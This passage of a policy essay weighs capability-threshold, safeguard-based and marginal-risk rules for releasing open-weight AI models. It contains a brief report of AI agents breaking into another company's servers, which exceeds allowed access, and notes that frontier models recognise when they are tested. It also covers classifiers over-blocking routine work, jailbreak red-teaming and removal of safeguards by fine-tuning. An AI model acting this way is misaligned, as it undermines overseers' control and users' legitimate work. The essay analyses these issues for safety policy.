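Supporters also argue that an open model crosses any given danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because a company keeps control over a model it hosts. Some models could therefore be hosted but not published. Yet safeguards on hosted models also fail unpredictably, so treating them more leniently makes sense only if the company notices misuse in time to stop it. That is hard to rely on if a single answer could do lasting damage. A consistent supporter would therefore set a second, higher limit for hosted models, above which only vetted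 users, or nobody outside the company, could have access. Hosted fine-tuning falls between hosting and publishing. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, acknowledges that it allows more serious misuse than a programming interface does, though less serious than published weights allow.

The argument also applies to theft, since a thief gets the same access to the weights as someone who downloads an open model. If a model is too dangerous to publish, its developer has to keep the weights secure, even if the model is good at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic (2026) argues in its *Advanced AI Framework* that even a model that poses no danger in deployment becomes a risk if someone can steal or secretly copy it. The company wants the law to require security in proportion to the damage a theft could do, along with regular penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in.

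Anthropic would hold outside evaluators to a similar standard if they receive model versions with weakened safeguards. This matters especially for a capability rule, because testing under such a rule requires a version that refuses nothing, which is also the most useful version to steal.

### Proposals for conditional openness

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, propose that developers earn openness by demonstrating safety. Most models could stay fully open, including many that are already available. If a frontier model exceeded a defined threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work this way. Other researchers could use a sandbox, an isolated environment for experimenting with a model without downloading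 its weights.

Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not fit into any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They hold that a model that can't be released safely "must not be released at all". They want AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests together with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, because formal international standards take too long to write.

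But they don't say where the thresholds should be, and "demonstrated safety" could mean two things. A developer might show that its model lacks a dangerous capability, or that the model has the capability but its safeguards resist removal. Only the first would satisfy a strict capability rule. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel allow for both. They would have evaluators decide whether a model at a given capability level is safe to release under current conditions, or which additional safeguards would make it safe.

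Thinking Machines is more explicit about safeguards. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it can't treat refusals as durable protection, because anyone with the weights can train them away. It would widen access gradually:

- Defenders get early access to the hosted model, so that they can find and patch weaknesses.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune it on the company's servers to build protective tools.
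- Vetted safety researchers can examine its internal workings.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows the developer how people try to misuse the model.
- The developer publishes the weights only if the evidence from all this supports it.

Thinking Machines followed part of this plan when it assessed its own model, Inkling. The company ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. Those versions gave no new uplift on weapons and cyber tasks and performed about as well as existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the model was unlikely to add material risk.

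That conclusion came from comparing Inkling with other models. The testing method fits a capability rule, but the decision was closer to a marginal-risk rule. Under that rule, Inkling could have passed even if every model in the comparison was dangerous. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling was not at the frontier and that its approach will have to change as its models get closer. It has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether society is ready.

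Both proposals would allow a developer to publish a very capable model that lacks specific dangerous knowledge. Under a capability rule, a developer that kept hazardous biology out of the training data could pass the test with the safeguards removed, but better refusal training would not affect the result.

### Anthropic's July 2026 statement

The dispute over open weights intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models and that dozens of companies had signed a letter opposing restrictions. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position on 27 July.

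He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main concern was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thought it didn't matter for this concern whether the weights were open. His secondary concern was that people might use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models might be seriously misaligned, pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. He thought open weights could increase these risks, because developers can't easily add guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the model. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

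Amodei supported three measures:

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and workarounds.
2. It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger one's output).
3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

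Whether open models are more dangerous, and whether developers can reduce the danger, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He added that the tests would have to be global to work, and would need China's agreement.

This falls short of a capability rule, because Amodei didn't say what should happen to a model that does badly. Under the company's June framework, if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account", a government agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict access to those already in use. This is much closer to a safeguard rule for hosted models, but it might work almost like a capability rule for open weights, since an agency would have little reason to count safeguards that a user can remove. The framework has no separate provision for open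 weights that would settle this.

The two documents also differ on whose models would be tested. The July statement calls for testing all sufficiently capable models. The June framework covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development, so a small company could publish a dangerous model without being covered. The framework does suggest adding a capability threshold later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

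In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) called the July conditions effectively a ban. He said Anthropic wanted to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He objected mainly to the crackdown on distillation, arguing that it would add nothing to safety, because testing would catch a dangerous capability however the model acquired it, and would only hurt cheaper competitors. He also expected mandatory testing to turn into paperwork that only the largest companies could afford. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks and other critics made a similar charge of regulatory capture.

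Masnick is right that distillation has little to do with whether a particular model is safe to publish. But Amodei justified the distillation measure mainly by competition with China, and Masnick's argument about testing is not a reply to that reason. The complaint about cost is stronger. Amodei favoured exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which would protect most small developers but not a small company that built a frontier model. Calling mandatory testing a ban is an exaggeration as long as a model can pass, and nobody can judge how many would pass until somebody sets the threshold.

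### Objections and replies

Capability tests can miss some of what a model can do. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary tests, which only send the model questions and grade the answers, give a lower bound on what it could do in an attacker's hands. Frontier models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Supporters of capability limits reply that evaluators should fine-tune the model for harm, have full access to its weights and leave a margin of safety. Even then, published weights stay available while attackers' methods improve, so a model could pass today and prove dangerous later. That is a reason to distrust a pass, but safeguards are also difficult to test, so it hardly favours relying on them instead.

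Vague thresholds are a more practical problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic's policy, as of 2025, only 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers. Two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a beginner, and a developer facing a legal ban would contest a finding that it does.

Capability thresholds also become outdated, though they should last longer than thresholds based on computing power, because a model that can help build a weapon is equally dangerous however little it cost to train. More models would reach the limit each year. OpenAI warns in its gpt-oss study that even small open models may reach its High level if progress continues at a similar pace. Better defences could justify raising the limit, and Thinking Machines expects some models that are too risky to publish today to become less risky. Anthropic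 proposes reviewing its criteria at least once a year. In such a review, most of the arguments for raising the limit will come from developers with a model waiting for release.

The hardest objection to a fixed limit is that it ignores what people can already get elsewhere. Commey argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other route to a similar one. In his mathematical model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Publishing the AI model adds to a group's capability only if the group still has no substitute. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so publication would help the defenders more,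 provided the AI model is equally useful to both.

These rates are assumptions, and Commey doesn't claim that the result favours publication. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model, would gain nearly its full capability. Any of the four release policies he compares can come out best, depending on the assumptions about misuse, defence and irreversible losses. Amodei's concern about biology suggests one set of assumptions that favours restriction. He fears that attackers could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. In that case, giving both sides the same model would help the attackers more.

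Supporters also distrust comparisons with existing models because new releases can raise the baseline. Özcan and colleagues point out that OpenAI released gpt-oss after judging it not substantially more dangerous than other models, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. A fixed limit would not rise with each release. But once an equally capable model is freely available, blocking the next one does little to stop attackers and still deprives legitimate users of it. Tse and colleagues accept this, and would require only lighter measures for models well below the closed frontier. A fixed limit is therefore most useful when applied to the first model that exceeds it.

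## The case for setting limits by how well safeguards hold

A capability limit treats two hosted models alike if both can help with an attack, even if anyone can get that help from the first and almost nobody can get it from the second. Supporters of a safeguard rule think this difference should decide whether a developer may deploy a model. A dangerous ability does harm only when someone who wants to cause harm can use it, and most people use the same ability for ordinary work. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that the knowledge a model uses to help a graduate student fix a failed lab procedure, or to contribute to a new therapy, could also help someone produce a dangerous virus.

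Much of the industry already describes its thresholds this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, defines a capability threshold as a level of ability that may pose unacceptable risk "absent effective mitigation measures". *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that if evaluators can measure how well safeguards work, governments and companies can base decisions about release and access on a stated result that others can check.

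Supporters don't claim that safeguards can be perfect. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model impervious to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The company aims to make jailbreaks require substantial resources and to find the serious ones before criminals do. It also combines several safeguards so that one failure does less damage, which the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) describes as common among developers. Makers of safes similarly rate them by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with tools. The owner chooses a rating based on the contents and how soon guards would arrive.

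### Building a safety case

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep people from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of test prompts or automated attacks, and have outsiders produce or check it.
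4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, let outside reviewers criticise the explanation, and consider publishing a redacted version.

These steps don't specify how strong a safeguard has to be. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which the institute helped write, shows one way to set that standard. Its hypothetical developer has a model that could give serious help with a weapon or attack, so the developer can't argue that the model is incapable. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold, T, such as a number of expected deaths or an amount of financial damage per year.

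The developer starts by specifying the type of attacker. In the example, this is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer must also use capability tests and expert judgement to show that the model doesn't add serious risk in any other way, for instance by helping a skilled team. If the developer can't show this, the case fails however well the safeguards hold against novices.

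The red team comes next. An earlier section described its curves of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Its budget has to match what the attacker could spend. Testers can use other AI models, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, and they can start with whichever harmful requests look easiest. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) supports this kind of testing, which uses a stated specification and a realistic attacker and covers the whole product instead of the model alone.

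The developer then converts the testers' results into a risk estimate. For each scenario, Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected damage per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

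Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing novices down. If a novice would make *Q* requests a day to an assistant that refused nothing, *r* requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take an additional E(r) days of searching for ways past them, so

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

The novice has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later, and some will have given up by then.

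Suppose, with invented figures, that experts expect 10 attempts a year, each lasting 100 days, and $1 billion of damage from each success. The chance of success is 1% without the assistant and 5% with a version that refuses nothing. A novice makes two requests a day, and red-teaming suggests that getting 60 requests past the safeguards takes 70 extra days. In 100 days, the novice therefore gets only as far as they would in 30 days with the unrestricted version. If that gives them a 2% chance of success, the expected damage is $100 million a year with no assistant, $200 million with the safeguarded one and $500 million with the unrestricted one. The safeguards cut the uplift from $400 million to $100 million, so the developer can deploy only if T is above $100 million. If evading the safeguards took longer than the assistant saved, novices would do better without it and the uplift would be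 zero.

Most of these inputs are expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that the assistant affects only how long an attempt takes. An assistant that made successful attacks more destructive would raise *D* as well, and the formula would not account for this unless the developer adjusted it.

### Time to detect and patch

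Many more people probe the safeguards after release than before it, so the hypothetical developer keeps its red team working. It also promises that if the estimated risk is heading above T, it will correct the deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which someone releases a universal jailbreak and every safeguard stops working at once. Risk still rises gradually because novices need time to complete an attempt. In their example, it takes three months to exceed T, which leaves the developer time to act. The one-month and three-month figures are both illustrative. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which seems optimistic if it gets much publicity.

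The argument works only for harms that take time to carry out. If an attacker could do severe damage within days of getting a few answers, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that an AI system can find a software flaw, write code to exploit it and act directly on other computers, while a biological attacker still has to get materials and work in a laboratory. A developer therefore has a better chance of patching its safeguards in time to prevent biological misuse than to prevent some cyber attacks.

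### Choosing the limit

A regulator can't work out what T should be from a safety case. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common minimum in place of each company's own threshold. For every type of attack, they multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They add up the extra harm due to AI and multiply it by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public programming interface, is less than 1 for restricted access, and can exceed 1 for open weights.

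A regulator could then compare a very capable model behind tight controls with a weaker one that anyone can download. Anterola and colleagues take their benchmark from the definition of catastrophic risk in the Californian and New York laws, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage.

Their figures for cyber risk are illustrative, and they say the evidence is weakest on how much release conditions change the harm, which is the estimate a safeguard rule depends on. For biology, where slow attacks leave the most time for patching, they found too little evidence to set a number.

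A regulator could avoid forecasting harm by measuring only how much it costs to break a model's safeguards. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates this cost in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its measure is what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

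FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that a model should withstand because other developers already defend against them. FAR.AI suggests that governments use the standard when buying AI systems and when deciding which models to test most closely. The standard is better at identifying bad safeguards than at certifying good ones, and FAR.AI warns that a model can pass without being secure. The cost of a jailbreak should also be judged against the model's capability, since $14,000 might deter someone planning a minor fraud but would hardly deter a funded group seeking a weapon.

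### What a regulator would have to do

A safeguard rule gives the regulator more continuing work than a capability limit does.

**Access for testers.** Evaluators need access to the product as customers will get it, with its classifiers and other tools running, and to a version without safeguards, which shows what a successful attacker would gain. SecureBio asks developers for both under AEF-1, a standard it helped write for independent evaluators. Government testers can add information relevant to national security that private ones can't, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that state bodies are well placed to do so. Anthropic has offered the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, but a rule couldn't depend on companies volunteering.

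A limit should state what kind of attacker the safeguards must withstand, and the regulator should choose that attacker or at least approve the choice. The same safeguards might keep out a lone novice for months and a skilled team for a day. A developer that picks its own attacker can therefore make weak safeguards look strong without falsifying any results.

A test result applies to one set of safeguards at one time. A new classifier, fine-tuning service or kind of jailbreak could invalidate an earlier pass, so safeguards need retesting. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends assessing each major form of deployment separately, because a company may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms. It also recommends stricter requirements as a model becomes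 more helpful for biological misuse, even if the model stays within the same capability tier.

The hypothetical developer in the example safety case acts on its own risk estimate. A regulator would need access to that estimate, a duty on developers to report serious jailbreaks promptly, and a deadline after which it could restrict the product. Neither California's reporting duty nor the EU's Code of Practice sets a trigger for withdrawing a product. Without one, officials have to improvise, as they did when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a report of a jailbreak.

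### What a failed attack proves

Suppose 50 testers each spend 100 hours on a system and none gets past its safeguards. At the 95% confidence level, this result is compatible with a success rate of nearly 6% among people of the same skill. Almost 60 of 1,000 such attackers might then succeed, and any one of them could share the method. New techniques add to the uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does not recommend a best combination of safeguards, partly because measuring their resilience to new attacks is still a research problem.

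Supporters have a reasonable reply for jailbreaks that become known. The safety case already assumes that the safeguards may collapse, and the continued testing, the bounties and the month-long deadline are there to limit the damage. A jailbreak that one attacker keeps secret is harder to deal with. Monitoring may still catch the attacker, but the developer can't patch a method it hasn't seen, and for the worst harms one attacker may be enough. Even so, some specialists have become more hopeful. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked on the robustness of AI systems for a decade and until recently doubted that developers could build effective defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

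### Who tests, and who pays for false alarms

Developers have a reason to prefer testers who fail to break their safeguards. SecureBio notes that companies often set the scope of outside tests and don't have to act on the findings. Published evidence has also been uneven. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had given decent evidence for their safeguards against biological misuse, though not a complete safety case, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own.

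Clymer and colleagues try to solve this with incentives. In their example, the developer hires contractors who have a record of breaking safeguards and own no shares in the company. It pays them a bonus for success and replaces those who do much worse than their colleagues. The developer also agrees not to train the safeguards on the testers' attacks except through its normal patching, since the tests would then overstate how well the safeguards hold against new attacks. These measures would help, but a company could quietly weaken any of them, so a regulator would do better to appoint or accredit the testers itself. As a further incentive, SecureBio proposes protecting developers from some legal liability if they submit their models to independent tests and fix what the testers find.

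Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it accepted more false alarms from its classifiers than in any earlier launch so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. A classifier it added in June 2026 blocked still more routine coding and debugging. A rule that penalised developers only for successful attacks would push them to accept even more false alarms. The GovAI report therefore recommends that companies publish how often they block harmless prompts, and that they offer vetted researchers fewer restrictions in exchange for closer oversight. Supporters can point out that a strict capability limit would deny all these users the entire model.

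Some misuse doesn't require a jailbreak. *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of a persuasive email, which could be used for marketing or phishing. No classifier can reliably tell which from the request alone, so the article argues for defences where the email is received, such as email scanners. A safeguard rule is better suited to the most serious harms, where at least some of the requests needed to cause them should look suspicious.

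### Where safeguards can be removed

The whole safety case depends on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues think it unlikely that any outsider would be both willing and able to remove them from a hosted model. That would change if the model were stolen. The AI Security Institute's principles leave protection against theft to other standards, so a safeguard rule would need a separate security requirement.

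Publishing a model's weights makes it much harder to defend the claim that its safeguards hold. According to the UK AI Security Institute, attackers can take just minutes to undo current defences that were added by fine-tuning. As with Anthropic's June framework, a rule based on safeguards would therefore work almost like a capability rule for open-weight models, even if it never mentioned them.

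Even for hosted models, one company's safeguards protect the public only as well as other companies' safeguards do. FAR.AI expects that an attacker refused by one model will try several others, and an easy jailbreak on a comparable model would make the first company's safeguards much less useful. A regulator would therefore have to hold every provider of a comparable model to the same standard, including providers based abroad and those who publish their weights.

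## The case for open release unless added risk is shown

A capability rule and a safeguard rule can both stop a developer from publishing a model even if no one has shown that publication would make an attack more likely. Supporters of open release argue that open weights have benefits a hosted model can't match, so the burden of proof should be on the government to show that a release would add to what attackers can already do before restricting it.

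### What openness offers

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the benefits come from people having their own copy of a model. A bank can run the model on its own machines without sending customer data to anyone. A researcher can keep the same version for years, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models, and nobody can then repeat experiments that used them. Safety filters also rule out some legitimate research, such as simulations of human behaviour that must include toxic speech.

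Open release also lets anyone who holds the weights decide what a model will refuse, a decision that the developer of a hosted model makes alone. Small companies can build on a model they couldn't afford to train (Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of Meta's Llama 2 series at about $6 million). And if products run on many different models, a flaw in one model does less damage.

Several of the 25 co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the paper acknowledges limits to these benefits. People can't tell from the weights alone what was in the training data. Open developers rarely see how people use their models, which makes the models harder to improve. Open models also do little to reduce concentration in the chip industry, and nobody has properly measured the economic gains.

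### The marginal-risk framework

The paper's main contribution is a way to assess the risk of open models, one type of misuse at a time. It has six steps:

1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, describe how someone would carry it out, and say who that person is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this misuse happens, or could happen, without open models.
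3. **Existing defences.** List what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** Work out what open models add, given the existing risk and defences. An assessor can also compare an open release with a hosted one, but then has to check how well the hosted safeguards work.
5. **Ease of defending.** Consider how defences could adapt, including with help from open models.
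6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, such as a forecast of how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues apply the steps to AI that searches software for security flaws. Possible attackers range from individuals to state-backed groups. They already have automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one, while defenders have to guard against all of them. Defenders use several layers of protection, run the same search tools first and pay outsiders who report flaws.

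In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. They accepted that a company can monitor a hosted model more closely than an open one, but defenders also look for flaws as part of ordinary security work, so the company may not be able to tell them from attackers. They expected AI to help defenders more than attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems, and concluded that the added risk was low.

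That conclusion rests on three stated assumptions: defenders keep better access to the best tools, they invest in using them, and better models don't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The third has held up least well. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, as described earlier, for cyber capabilities far beyond those of any model in 2024, and an assessor would now have to repeat the analysis for open models approaching that level.

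The same method can count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models add considerable risk in the case of sexual images of real people made without their consent. Non-experts can use copies of the models altered to depict a particular person, and the models run on ordinary phones and laptops. It was too late to contain the underlying models, so they favoured action against the altered copies and the images.

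The framework doesn't specify when a government should step in. Kapoor and colleagues note that it has no way to weigh risks against benefits, leaves out the cost of withholding a model, and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A marginal-risk rule fills part of this gap by letting the developer publish by default when evidence of added risk is missing. This default would decide many cases. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against the framework's six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but that it can't show an added risk by itself. Someone who worries more about irreversible harm could accept all of this and still prefer to withhold a model by default when the evidence is missing.

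### From monitoring to promotion

The US government took up this reasoning in July 2024. After President Biden asked for advice on open models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gathered 332 public comments. NTIA concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, monitor the risks and stay ready to act.

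In its *Background* chapter, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models or other technologies such as search engines, and added by future releases beyond the risk from open models already available. Most commenters supported a marginal-risk approach, including Meta and Microsoft but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats.

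For each risk, NTIA wanted the government to choose warning signs, set a threshold for each sign and prepare possible responses. Restrictions would become an option once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. NTIA saw that evidence of this could come too late, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. It therefore recommended watching the best closed models to anticipate what open ones would soon be able to do.

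NTIA called the delay between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones the "policymaking runway". It advised measuring this delay because a restriction works best before any open model has the capability. The delay may be short. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability in July 2026. Few legislatures could pass a law in that time, so a government that wanted to wait for evidence would need its legal powers in place beforehand.

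Restrictions also have drawbacks, including three listed in NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter: slower safety research, developers moving to more permissive countries, and possible court challenges from people who regard publishing weights as protected speech. A badly chosen threshold could also miss existing harms. For example, the models people use to make sexual images without consent are much smaller than the ones NTIA had been asked to study.

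The Trump administration revoked Biden's order and went further in favour of openness. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and calls on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. The measures include improving access to computing power for start-ups and academics and encouraging smaller businesses to use open models.

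A separate part of the plan has the government test frontier models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. But the section on open models sets no threshold at which a bad result would stop a release, a possibility NTIA had left open. The voluntary testing scheme of August 2026 reportedly exempts open-weight models, which would leave the government with less of the early evidence that NTIA's approach depended on.

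### The July 2026 letter

A year later, the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models, and most of the best Chinese models have open weights. On 23 July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though Fortune (2026) reported that he did not directly oppose a ban. The next day Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions on open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that 25 organisations had signed it.

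The original version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists among its supporters Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, the security company CrowdStrike, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google were missing, but both joined over the following weekend, according to Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Masnick attributes their change of mind to the attention their absence had attracted.

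Amazon and SpaceX also signed after the launch. CBS News reported a total of more than 70 companies, but Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gave more than 270 a day later. Anthropic is not on Microsoft's list, and its chief executive published the separate statement described earlier.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a published model and can't easily trace or reverse changes to it. They oppose a ban mainly because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If many people can examine a model, more people can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

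This last argument relies on a comparison with open-source software that is only partly convincing. When a volunteer finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can publish a fix, and most users have good reason to install it. But someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a better safeguard. Outside scrutiny can improve the next model and the defences around it, but it doesn't fix the copies that attackers already have.

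The letter also sets a stricter standard for restrictions than Kapoor and colleagues do. Its signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas an assessor using the six steps could find an added risk through experiments before anyone was hurt. If a government had to wait for harm, copies of the dangerous model would already be in circulation. But the signatories support testing and red-teaming and object only to "premature" restrictions, so they might accept strong experimental evidence. They don't specify what evidence would be enough or who should produce it.

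The number of signatures shows how broad the industry's support is, but it is weak evidence about risk. Many signatories profit from open models. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to the companies that run them.

### If hosted models can be broken too

Supporters of open release also argue that if attackers can use jailbreaks to get dangerous help from a hosted model, publishing its weights adds less risk than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues make a version of this point when they warn assessors not to assume that a closed release is safer. They cite research in which fine-tuning weakened a hosted model's safeguards.

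In an invented example, 100 people want a model's help with an attack, and 80 would get it if the weights were public. If the developer instead hosts the model behind weak safeguards and 60 people get past them, publishing the weights would let 20 more people get help. If the safeguards are strong and only 5 get past, publishing would let 75 more get help. The argument for open release therefore weakens as hosted safeguards improve. Leading models differ widely in how hard they are to jailbreak, as described earlier, so the argument can't apply equally to all of them.

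The main reply is that these figures apply to a single moment. A company that hosts a model can notice misuse, ban the account, patch the jailbreak or withdraw the model, so the 60 may fall to 10 within weeks, while nothing comparable reduces the 80. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

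Monitoring works less well when misuse looks like ordinary work. Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. Vetted access to a less restricted hosted model might also have worked, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance.

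NTIA acknowledged that people jailbreak closed models and fine-tune them through programming interfaces, but judged that open models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. Jailbreaks are a good reason to measure the difference between open and hosted release instead of assuming it is large, though they don't show that it is small.

### When small additions accumulate

The most serious objection to a marginal-risk rule is that its baseline rises with each release. Suppose a rule blocks any release that raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous task by more than 5 percentage points. If the chance starts at 10% and each of ten new models adds 4 points, the rule allows all ten and the chance reaches 50%.

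In general, if *r₀* is the risk at the start and *rᵢ* the risk after release *i*, the additions sum to the whole increase:

(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ − r₀

A rule that lets each release add at most *ε* of risk still allows *n* releases to add as much as *nε*. A developer could split one large improvement into several smaller releases that each pass.

Supporters can answer that the moving baseline is still correct for any single decision, because once a model that gets beginners to 46% is freely available, blocking the next one prevents at most a 4-point increase. That is true, but it doesn't justify applying the rule to a whole series of releases. If the government had measured every release from the original 10%, it would have blocked the second model, at 18%, and the later ones would have faced the same limit.

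A better answer is that defences can improve between releases. If companies fix the flaws each new model can find before attackers exploit them, the risk may fall back before the next release instead of accumulating. The framework's fifth step requires an assessor to consider this. But defences have to improve as fast as the models do, which is more plausible for software that companies can update in days than for biological defences that take years to build.

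NTIA's third condition measures new models against those already released, so the baseline moves as more models are released. But the agency also warned that releasing an unsafe system isn't wise just because others exist. Its proposed thresholds could partly solve the problem by tracking total risk as well, since its sample monitoring plan tracks how many people could make a weapon, however many models contributed.

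Closed models can also distort the baseline. Suppose a hosted model has a dangerous capability, but its safeguards stop nearly everyone from using it. If assessors compare a new open model with what the hosted one could do without safeguards, the new release seems to add nothing, even though it would give everyone a capability that few could use before. Assessors have to compare the new model with what attackers can actually get.

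A regulator could avoid most of this drift by fixing the baseline at a certain date, or by leaving other AI models out of it, as California's definition of catastrophic risk does for information. But like a fixed capability limit, such a rule may eventually block models that give attackers nothing new. A compromise would judge each release by the risk it adds, but also cap the total increase in risk since a fixed date. Developers below the cap could publish freely unless someone showed a substantial added risk. Once the cap was reached, the rule would work like a capability rule, and the regulator would have to decide how much total risk to accept, a decision that a marginal-risk rule otherwise postpones.

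## The case for controlling hosting, access and use

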